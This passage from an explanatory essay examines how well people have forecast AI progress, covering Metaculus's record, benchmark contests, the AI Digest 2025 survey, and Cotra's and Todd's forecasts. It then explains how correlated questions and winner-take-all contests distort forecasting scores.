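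A group could get earlier feedback by checking forecasters' reasons, which are available long before outcomes. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model score more than 55,000 written explanations from the intelligence agency's tournament for sixty patterns, such as using statistics or oversimplifying. The combined score correlated 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season, but only 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. Human raters did worse, partly because they favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to a forecast's accuracy. A team could use such a check to find careless reasoning in January, but it would not have shown Lifland that 2033 was too late.

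### Metaculus's record on AI questions

A dispute arose in 2023 over whether Metaculus users could forecast AI at all. Critics calculated that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on yes/no questions about AI, much worse than the platform's average across all subjects. That score was "near chance", since always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Metaculus replied that this figure covered only some of the questions. For all 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, the score was 0.207. Metaculus added that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on events whose true probability is between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation that treated the questions as independent and the community prediction as perfectly calibrated, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

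The reply is right that 0.207 is compatible with good calibration, but the critics were asking whether the forecasts were informative. Always saying 50% is also an easy baseline to beat. If 30% of the questions had resolved yes, someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, almost as good as the community. That baseline is somewhat too strong, because nobody would have known the percentage in advance. Early forecasts were less accurate. The community prediction scored 0.254 a year before the outcome, although only 13 questions had been open that long.

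Forecasts were better on the 88 numerical questions. The community prediction had an average CRPS of 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range, and Metaculus calculated a less than 0.1% chance that luck would close that gap. But someone could enter an even spread without looking up the current value. In a separate analysis of Metaculus's tournament on AI progress, Open Philanthropy found that only about 70% of the final predictions beat an even spread. The average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site.

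Metaculus also had a second combined forecast, which gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards the extremes. It did clearly better than the community prediction on the yes/no questions, scoring 0.182, but slightly worse on the numerical ones, scoring 0.103. According to Metaculus, the community had already been overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst, so making the forecast more extreme lowered its score. People had again been too cautious with probabilities and too sure of their ranges, although the extra weight for good forecasters may explain part of the gain on yes/no questions.

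Metaculus doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure for AI questions since. The 0.207 covers forecasts that resolved by early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence of how well the community forecasts AI now.

### From one-year questions to 2035

Suppose Lena keeps forecasting and by 2030 has an excellent record on questions that resolve within a year. She also says there is a 42% chance of AGI by 2035. Her record is some reason to take that number seriously, since it shows she is careful with probabilities and understands how AI is currently developing. How much more it supports her forecast depends on whether the same skill works over longer periods.

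Sempere doubts that practice on short-range questions improves long-range forecasting. Feedback on long-range forecasts arrives too slowly for anyone to practise, and short-range questions may teach habits that fail later, such as predicting that nothing will change. In a world with a 2% chance of a terrible pandemic each year, one forecaster might say 2% every year and another 0%. There is a 55% chance that thirty years will pass without a pandemic, and then the forecaster who said 0% has a perfect record while the one who was right looks slightly worse. If the pandemic comes in the fiftieth year, their average Brier scores are still almost the same, at 0.0196 for the 2% forecaster and 0.0200 for the 0% forecaster (lower is better), although the log score would give the 0% forecast an infinite penalty.

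A forecaster who gives a small yearly chance to a sudden jump in AI's abilities is in the same position as the one who says 2%. In recent years, though, forecasters have lost points on AI more often by expecting too little change than too much. They may now be learning to extend the trend, which works well from one year to the next but could be badly wrong by 2035 if progress stalls or speeds up.

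There is little direct evidence about long-range forecasting. Sempere quotes Tetlock's 2015 view that nobody had shown they could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and some lucky hits. In Tetlock's early research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance on forecasts five years ahead. In a 2023 study, experts' forecasts of slow-moving political changes 25 years ahead did much better, with a Brier score of 0.07. That score may show less foresight than it seems to, because if such changes happen 8% of the time, always forecasting 8% would also score 0.07.

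Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that no forecast of AGI has ever resolved as correct, since AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a track record on the question itself. Someone who is well calibrated on whether a model will pass 90% on an exam next year may still be poorly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence. There is no evidence on whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more here. In an earlier analysis of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, the experts' predictions could not be distinguished from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

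Sarma and colleagues recommend more forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. They say people with long timelines should reconsider if an AI system completes a software project of several weeks on its own. Lena could use this event to break up her AGI forecast. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that it will happen by the end of 2031, a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 if it does, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Together these give her a 42% chance of AGI by 2035 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42). At the end of 2031, she can score the 80% and change her AGI forecast to either 50% or 10%, four years before she would otherwise have learned anything. But the 50% and the 10%, which express most of what she believes about AGI, will still be untested.

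How much forecasters can learn from their scores depends on the milestones they choose. Sarma and colleagues describe a dispute over whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI or a new approach is needed. Both sides expect benchmark results to keep improving, so they could give the same answers to a hundred benchmark questions and earn identical forecasting scores while disagreeing by decades about when AGI will arrive. A better milestone would be strong performance on kinds of problems unlike anything in a system's training, because the two sides expect different results there. Sarma and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to design a test that reliably measures this.

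## What recorded forecasts of AI progress have shown

In forecasts recorded since 2021, people have usually expected AI systems to improve more slowly than they did, and those with excellent general forecasting records have often been the most cautious. In 2025, though, several hundred people forecast benchmark scores fairly well but badly underestimated how much money AI companies would make.

### The first contests

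In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Contestants predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 on four benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, a test of understanding short videos, and a test of recognising pictures altered to fool the system.

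At the first deadline, the combined forecast for MATH was 12.7%, and the best score was 50.3%. For MMLU, the figures were 57% and 68%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on video and somewhat slower on altered images.

The MATH result depended heavily on the date. A system called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day of the deadline. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have looked too optimistic, at nearly twice the true figure. The forecasters' range was still too narrow, because a good forecast would have left room for such a jump. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed to a similar jump on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

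Part of the error came from Hypermind's website, which limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that without this limit there was a 40% chance his MMLU range would have included the result. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile, the value he thought it had only a 5% chance of exceeding. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026 with a tool that had no such limit. They gave only about a one in four chance that the score would exceed 50.3% even by then.

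Steinhardt then recorded his own forecasts for June 2023. He had given a 59% chance that the MATH score would be higher than the actual 69.6%, and a 34% chance that the MMLU score would be higher than the actual one, so neither result was a surprise. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he rated the Metaculus community prediction about as good as his own. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt had estimated would come from simply combining two published methods.

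Two results are too few to show skill, but the reasons Steinhardt had published make luck a less likely explanation for his success. He had foreseen most of the sources of improvement on MATH, though he forgot that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The Institute has since scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts each assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

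| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but neither group thought any of them likely. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, but AI had passed that score by June 2023. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better partly because more of them had heard about Minerva, which appeared close to the first deadline.

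Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Expecting slow progress hurt the superforecasters' accuracy on AI, but they seem to have compensated on subjects where little changed. For example, both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, but the experts expected more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

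The typical participant did no better than a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

The tournament's designers hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters share a view of humanity's long-term prospects. So far, the correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and forecasts of existential risk by 2100 has been close to zero, so people can't use these scores to decide whose worries about AI to trust. Some questions that resolve in 2030 bear more directly on the dispute. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

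### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, 413 of whom appear in the final ranking. The organisers recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter, so they were not representative of experts or of the public. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less.

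Half of them also thought there was at least a 50% chance that by 2030 machines would be able to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% thought the same for 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and the last column lists the share of ranges that did.

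| Measure | Starting figure in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
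| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

(The 86% for OSWorld probably refers to the result that Epoch AI first published, 66.3%.)

About 78% of all the ranges given by AI Digest respondents contained the outcome, close to the 80% they were aiming for. But well under half of the respondents gave ranges, and those who did may have been the more careful ones. Carlini's readers did far worse on the programming contest, where at most half of their 90% ranges could have contained the outcome.

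The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three questions resolved "yes". The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If the organisers had voided the weapons question, as they once planned to, the average would have been 0.14.

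On weapons, many respondents argued that models were unlikely to help experts invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the criteria also counted meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how much of that help models could give.

### Why the survey's forecasts missed

A few dozen respondents explained their reasoning. On Cybench, some thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny. Others said the tasks looked hard, but they didn't extrapolate from the trend in scores. The survey's starting figure was 10 percentage points too low, which may have mattered just as much. If respondents had added the same gain to the correct figure, the median forecast would have been 72% and the error half as large.

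On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected companies to train their models specifically for this popular test. They also thought scores would rise quickly once models could solve most of the problems. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is puzzled that the score didn't get closer to 90%. It estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, and in its own tests at least one model has solved 87% of all the problems.

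The starting score may again partly explain the forecasting error. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7%, which some respondents treated as the current record. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score because o3 had been given five attempts at each problem, so the record in December 2024 under the survey's rules was 62%. A respondent who started from 71.7% and forecast 88% expected a gain of about 16 points, while the actual gain from 62% was 19 points.

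The pooled forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was almost perfect, but partly by coincidence. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to 24%, and about 10 points too high afterwards. In May 2025, Epoch AI's reviewer also expected the score to pass 50% by the end of the year, and now admits to having read too much into o3's sudden jump.

A few forecasts for RE-Bench were impossibly high, exceeding 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its seven tasks. Epoch AI suspects that these respondents hadn't noticed the limit, although the survey form listed it.

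Revenue forecasts had the largest error. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, only two clearly had revenue for the whole year in mind instead of annualised revenue. The outdated starting figure mattered more, accounting for about $6 billion of the $14 billion error. With the correct figure, the same expected growth would have given a median forecast of about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold and many respondents expected it to double or triple.

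Respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion. Those who thought more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the country's top problem expected people to become alarmed about job losses and safety. Most of the others probably chose a round number, such as 1% or 2%, without thinking hard about it. Epoch AI notes that good data to extrapolate from was scarcer for questions like these than for benchmarks.

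### Why short and long timelines scored alike

Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good at forecasting, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time. The 2025 scores therefore give little indication of which group is right about the longer term.

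The groups did make different forecasts. On FrontierMath, for example, people with short timelines tended to expect higher scores. But the outcome fell near the middle of all the forecasts, so people on either side were wrong by similar amounts. Higher forecasts were more accurate on Cybench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, so these differences partly cancelled out.

A year may be too short to separate short timelines from long ones. If human-level AI requires some ability to double ten times, someone who expects it in five years expects two doublings a year, while someone who expects it in ten expects one. After a year, their forecasts differ by only a factor of two, and the timing of a single model release could hide that difference.

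Some people with long timelines also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think the scores are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who had a median date for AGI of around 2031, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. According to Epoch AI, one crucial disagreement between them is over how well benchmarks measure that progress. Asking both of them to forecast next year's scores would do little to settle this disagreement.

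The survey also included few sceptics of human-level AI. Because 90% of respondents gave a date of 2040 or earlier, most of the "long timelines" group expected it within about fifteen years. People who think it is a century away, or impossible, might have scored much worse or much better.

The AI Futures Project suggests that a naive reading of the results points to human-level AI in 2030, because the median respondent expected it then and was about right on benchmarks. The same reasoning would support a later date equally well, since respondents who expected it later were just as accurate.

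### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in the 2025 survey. She registered her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, so she beat nearly all of the 275 people who answered knowing about o3. She still overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Reviewing her record in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she concluded that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that people are usually thought to do the reverse, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating how useful AI will be.

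She had forecast revenue of about $17 billion. When she looked into why she had missed, she at first thought she had confused annualised revenue with total revenue for 2025, which did come to about $17 billion. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected. In that case, the miss came from the outdated starting figure rather than the confusion. If she had written a sentence explaining her forecast in December 2024, she would not have had to work this out afterwards.

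Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 mostly extended recent trends. METR had measured a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the best model, and she forecast 24 hours, a doubling about every five months. She gave a 60% chance that the figure would fall between 15 and about 40 hours. She expected a FrontierMath score of about 80% and combined revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion.

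All three medians now look too low. In early March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that FrontierMath scores reached 94% by September. He also puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, so the total for the three companies will probably end the year above Cotra's median but within her range. Her median might have been closer without an arithmetic error. She described $110 billion as about five times the 2025 figure, but it is only 3.6 times, and five times would have been about $150 billion.

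Cotra also chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

| Area | About 80% likely | Verdict | About 20% likely | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
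| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make a long game of high quality | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

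Cotra estimates that AI is reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. A rough count supports the lower end of that range. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. About three-fifths of the period had passed by 13 August, so at an even pace AI would have completed three. She seems to count four, a third more than that, including the visual novel and the mathematics paper. If those two don't count, AI had completed only two and was behind her forecast.

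The forecast about the mathematics paper is an example of one whose criteria nobody tested beforehand. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. But several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. She had mainly been thinking of the mathematics, so she considers her forecast beaten "in spirit". The two AI models that helped her with the scoring disagreed about the birthday party. One concluded that AI had probably organised such a party without anyone publicising it, and the other that it had not.

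In January she had also given a 10% chance that, by the end of 2026, the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and have its progress slow by less than a quarter. She didn't automatically raise her probabilities for such extreme events when AI began completing the ten tasks early, because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and those also tend to be easier for AI. Her caution seems right, since beating Pokémon is weak evidence that an AI could run a research laboratory.

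The direction of a forecaster's errors in one year is a poor guide to the next, even for a strong forecaster. Cotra, who came third out of 413, made forecasts that were too high on most benchmarks in 2025 and too low in 2026. Lowering her 2026 forecasts to correct for the 2025 errors would have made them even less accurate.

### Who has underestimated AI since early 2025

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over about 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He thought company leaders were almost the only ones who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Much of his evidence comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

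| Measure and date | Other forecasts | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% | Not given | 5.7% |
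| Annualised AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion (all leading companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take until 2030 to reach 97%, but they were nearly there by September 2026. Of his forecasts, he thinks only the one for revenue might prove too high. Even the scenario *AI 2027* had its leading company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But AI Futures Project finds that measurable progress overall has been slower than in the scenario.

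The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave only a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. Yet AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the September result holds up, Aidan McLau's forecast of such a solution in 2025, though wrong, missed by only about nine months, compared with 28 years for the researchers' median.

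Todd blames his errors on two habits. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new, but the faster trend continued. He also tended to think in percentage points, although low scores tend to grow by multiplying. If a score has gone from 2% to 4%, the next step of the same size is to 8%, not 6%. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

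His main conclusion about superforecasters fits the results of the 2022 tournament, where they gave the AI outcomes that occurred less than half the probability that experts did. The two sets of forecasts were separate and made about three years apart. So far, forecasters with strong records on other subjects have tended to be cautious about AI capabilities and not especially accurate.

The evidence that company leaders forecast well is weaker. Todd says that someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. But he found this rule after seeing the results, and a year-long window is easy to hit. Most of the leaders' statements also lacked probabilities, so nobody can score them alongside the panel's forecasts.

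Todd's timing also makes forecasters look more cautious than they may turn out to be. He wrote in October 2026 about many forecasts for the end of December. A forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as the real figure passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. An early count will therefore find many underestimates and hardly any overestimates. This can't explain the results for FrontierMath, where AI's score was already nearly three times Todd's figure with three months to go, but it might affect the results for revenue and time horizons.

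The results also depend on the choice of measures. Most of them concern mathematics, software and AI companies' sales, where progress has been fastest. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. The AI Digest respondents overestimated how worried the public would be. It is therefore fair to say that almost everyone underestimated what AI systems can do and how much people pay for them, but not how much the rest of society has changed.

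LEAP's members have changed their views only modestly. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked them again in 2026 how important AI would turn out to be, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down. The level they considered most likely shifted more clearly. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

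The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to identify the most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other topics. That will be easier after 31 December 2026, when Cotra's forecasts, the panel's questions about 2026 and the new AI Digest survey can all be scored. Anyone whose forecasts were too high will then lose points as well.

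## Why many forecasts about AI can amount to few tests

Most measures of AI progress depend on the same few causes, mainly computing power, better algorithms and investment. A forecaster who misjudges one of these will make many errors in the same direction on questions about 2026, so a score over twenty questions may reflect only one or two independent guesses. Nobody can see how the same forecasts would have done if those causes had turned out differently.

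### Twenty questions with one cause

Suppose AI progress next year will be either fast or slow, with equal probability. A platform asks twenty yes/no questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain score on a benchmark. Each question has a 90% chance of resolving yes if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Given the speed of progress, the questions resolve independently of one another.

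Ines knows all this but doesn't know which kind of year it will be. The overall chance of a yes on any question is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, so she says 50% to all twenty. Max has the same information but says 90% to all twenty. Their expected Brier scores (lower is better) are:

| Forecaster | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
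| Max, always 90% | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

Max does much worse on average, as he should under a proper scoring rule, but he still beats Ines about half the time. He beats her when at least fifteen of the twenty questions resolve yes, which happens in 99% of fast years and almost never in slow ones.

Ines gave the best probabilities anyone could have given, but her calibration chart will look bad whether the year is fast or slow. All her forecasts are at 50%, but about eighteen of the events will happen in a fast year and about two in a slow one. If the questions were independent, a result that lopsided would occur only about once in 2,500 times, so the chart would seem to prove that she is badly calibrated. Max's chart would look perfect in a fast year.

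Rewording half the questions to ask whether something will not happen would improve her chart but not her ranking, because Max could answer 10% on those questions and get the same score as before.

Log scores also exaggerate the evidence. Adding them up is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities that a person gave to what happened. If eighteen of the twenty events happen, Max's product is about 1,600 times as large as Ines's. But Ines did not think the questions were independent. She gave a fast year a 50% chance and, if it came, expected the same results as Max. Max in effect gave a fast year a 100% chance, so the outcome favours him by only two to one.

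### How many questions the twenty are worth

The correlation between two questions, r, measures how strongly their outcomes go together, from 0 for unrelated questions to 1 for questions that always resolve the same way. In the example, two questions both resolve yes with probability 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41. If they were independent, the probability would be 0.25. Dividing the excess of 0.16 by the variance of a single outcome, which is also 0.25, gives r = 0.64.

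Now take the average of n outcomes, each with variance v. Their sum contains n variances of size v and n(n − 1) covariances of size rv, so the variance of the average is:

> (nv + n(n − 1)rv) / n² = v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent outcomes has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions, which is how many independent questions would carry as much information:

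> m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For Ines and Max, this is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.64), or about 1.5.

Researchers use the same correction when they study pupils in classes or patients in clinics. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* calls the denominator the design effect, and multiplies the planned number of students by it to make up for the similarity within each group. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that if all the patients in a practice are identical, there is no advantage in measuring more than one of them.

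| Correlation r | 20 questions count as | 100 questions count as | Most that any number can count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.64 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The effective number of independent questions cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between questions, so even a small correlation matters in a long list. A forecaster who always gives 80% where an AI gives 70%, and whose 80% is correct, needs about 250 independent questions to show that their forecasts are better. If r is 0.05, a list of questions about a single year is equivalent to at most 20 independent questions, however long it is.

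Forecasters can estimate r from their own beliefs. If two questions each seem 50% likely to Ines and the first resolves yes, she would raise her forecast for the second to 82%. When both questions start at 50%, r is twice the new probability minus 1, which here gives 0.64. Someone who would move only to 60% believes r is 0.2.

The twenty questions are still a very good way to find out whether AI progress was fast that year, even though they are a poor way to find out whether Ines or Max is the better forecaster. If the first three resolve yes, someone who started out 50% sure that progress is fast should now be 99.9% sure.

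### Whether AI questions share causes

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and finds a median correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same field, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different fields. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single underlying dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores.

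These figures can't simply be used as r in the formula, because they measure how similarly benchmarks rank models. The value of r depends on whether results on different benchmarks surprise forecasters together, for example whether coding scores also rise faster than expected when mathematics scores do. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost everything, which Epoch AI notes raises the correlations, but every forecaster already expected that improvement.

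Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the common dimension. Models may have one deep ability that improves everything at once, or developers may work separately on many unrelated skills because customers want them all. A weaker pattern in the data, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness", gives some support to the second explanation. Several of Anthropic's models were strong at using computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because of the company's priorities. If developers have to improve each skill separately, the answers to questions about different skills should be less correlated. But those answers would still share a cause, because developers pay for every improvement and a fall in investment would slow them all.

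The AI Digest survey for 2025 looks like a counterexample, because respondents were about right on most benchmarks but too low on revenue and too high on public concern. A single cause that affected everything equally would not produce this pattern, so r across the whole survey is probably well below 0.64. Counting benchmarks, revenue and public opinion as three subjects seems fairer than counting them as one.

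This doesn't show that the benchmarks were independent. If the overall pace of progress is close to what people expected, it adds little to forecast errors, and most of the error is specific to each question. The errors will then be small and scattered even if r is high. In a year when the pace is surprising, they would fall in the same direction. Measuring r directly would take many years of forecasts, and few groups have more than four or five years' worth.

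Over a longer period, forecasters have mostly been wrong in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI then solved one. Some experts think such misses may be "one big correlated failure" and don't think forecasters need to change their methods. Three independent events that each have a 5% chance would all happen once in 8,000 times. If they share one cause, they could all happen as often as once in 20 times, which is ordinary bad luck.

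That defence is reasonable for misses within one year, but it gets weaker if the misses continue in later years. People whose forecasts were too low in 2022 could have raised them for 2023. If forecasters make full use of what they know, their errors in one year shouldn't predict their errors in the next, so a second year of underestimates is new evidence against them. This doesn't apply to forecasts that people made in 2022 and never revised, which are still one set of guesses even if the questions resolved in different years.

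### Records that treat questions as independent

When Metaculus simulated its record on 64 yes/no questions about AI, it assumed that each resolved independently. If the scores had a correlation of even 0.05, the 64 questions would count as about 15 independent ones, and the simulated results would spread about twice as widely. A perfectly calibrated community would then score worse than the actual community did more than a third of the time, instead of nearly a quarter.

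This weakens the evidence both that the community is poorly calibrated and that it is skilled. Metaculus estimated a chance of less than 0.1% that luck explained its results on numerical questions. That estimate has the same weakness, because it came from repeatedly drawing random samples from the resolved questions, which treats them as independent. With a correlation of 0.05 between questions, the chance could be as high as about 9%.

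The AI Digest survey has a similar problem. According to Epoch AI's counts for each question, respondents gave 906 ranges at 80% confidence, and about 78% of them contained the outcome. The ranges concern only seven outcomes, so this result is not the very strong evidence of good calibration that 906 separate tests would provide. For example, one surprise in revenue made dozens of ranges miss.

Astral Codex Ten describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tests AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. The researchers can replay the game many times from the same saved position and compare a forecast with the whole spread of results. Such a test could show that Ines's 50% was right and Max's 90% was wrong. But a forecaster who predicts Freeciv well may not predict AI progress well.

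### Why contests reward gambling

If a contest pays only the winner, Max has a good reason to say 90%. Suppose a third person, Ruth, answers 10% to every question. Max almost always wins in years when AI progress is fast, and Ruth almost always wins when it is slow. Ines has the best expected score but comes first outright in about one contest in 400.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) describes the usual contest geometrically. The winner is the person whose list of forecasts is closest to the list of outcomes. Ines's list of 50% forecasts is equally far from every possible set of outcomes, so someone who moves their forecasts away from 50% in the right direction will be closer. Two contestants who are unsure enough about the outcomes and about each other's skill will give forecasts near their true beliefs, but a public leaderboard removes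 some of that uncertainty.

In a milder example, each question has a two-thirds chance of a yes in one kind of world and a one-third chance in the other. The correlation between questions is only 0.11, but with enough questions, the honest forecaster again almost never wins. Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, also quote the winner of a real 2022 contest, who structured the answers to "maximize my probability of winning" and preferred predictions that few competitors had made.

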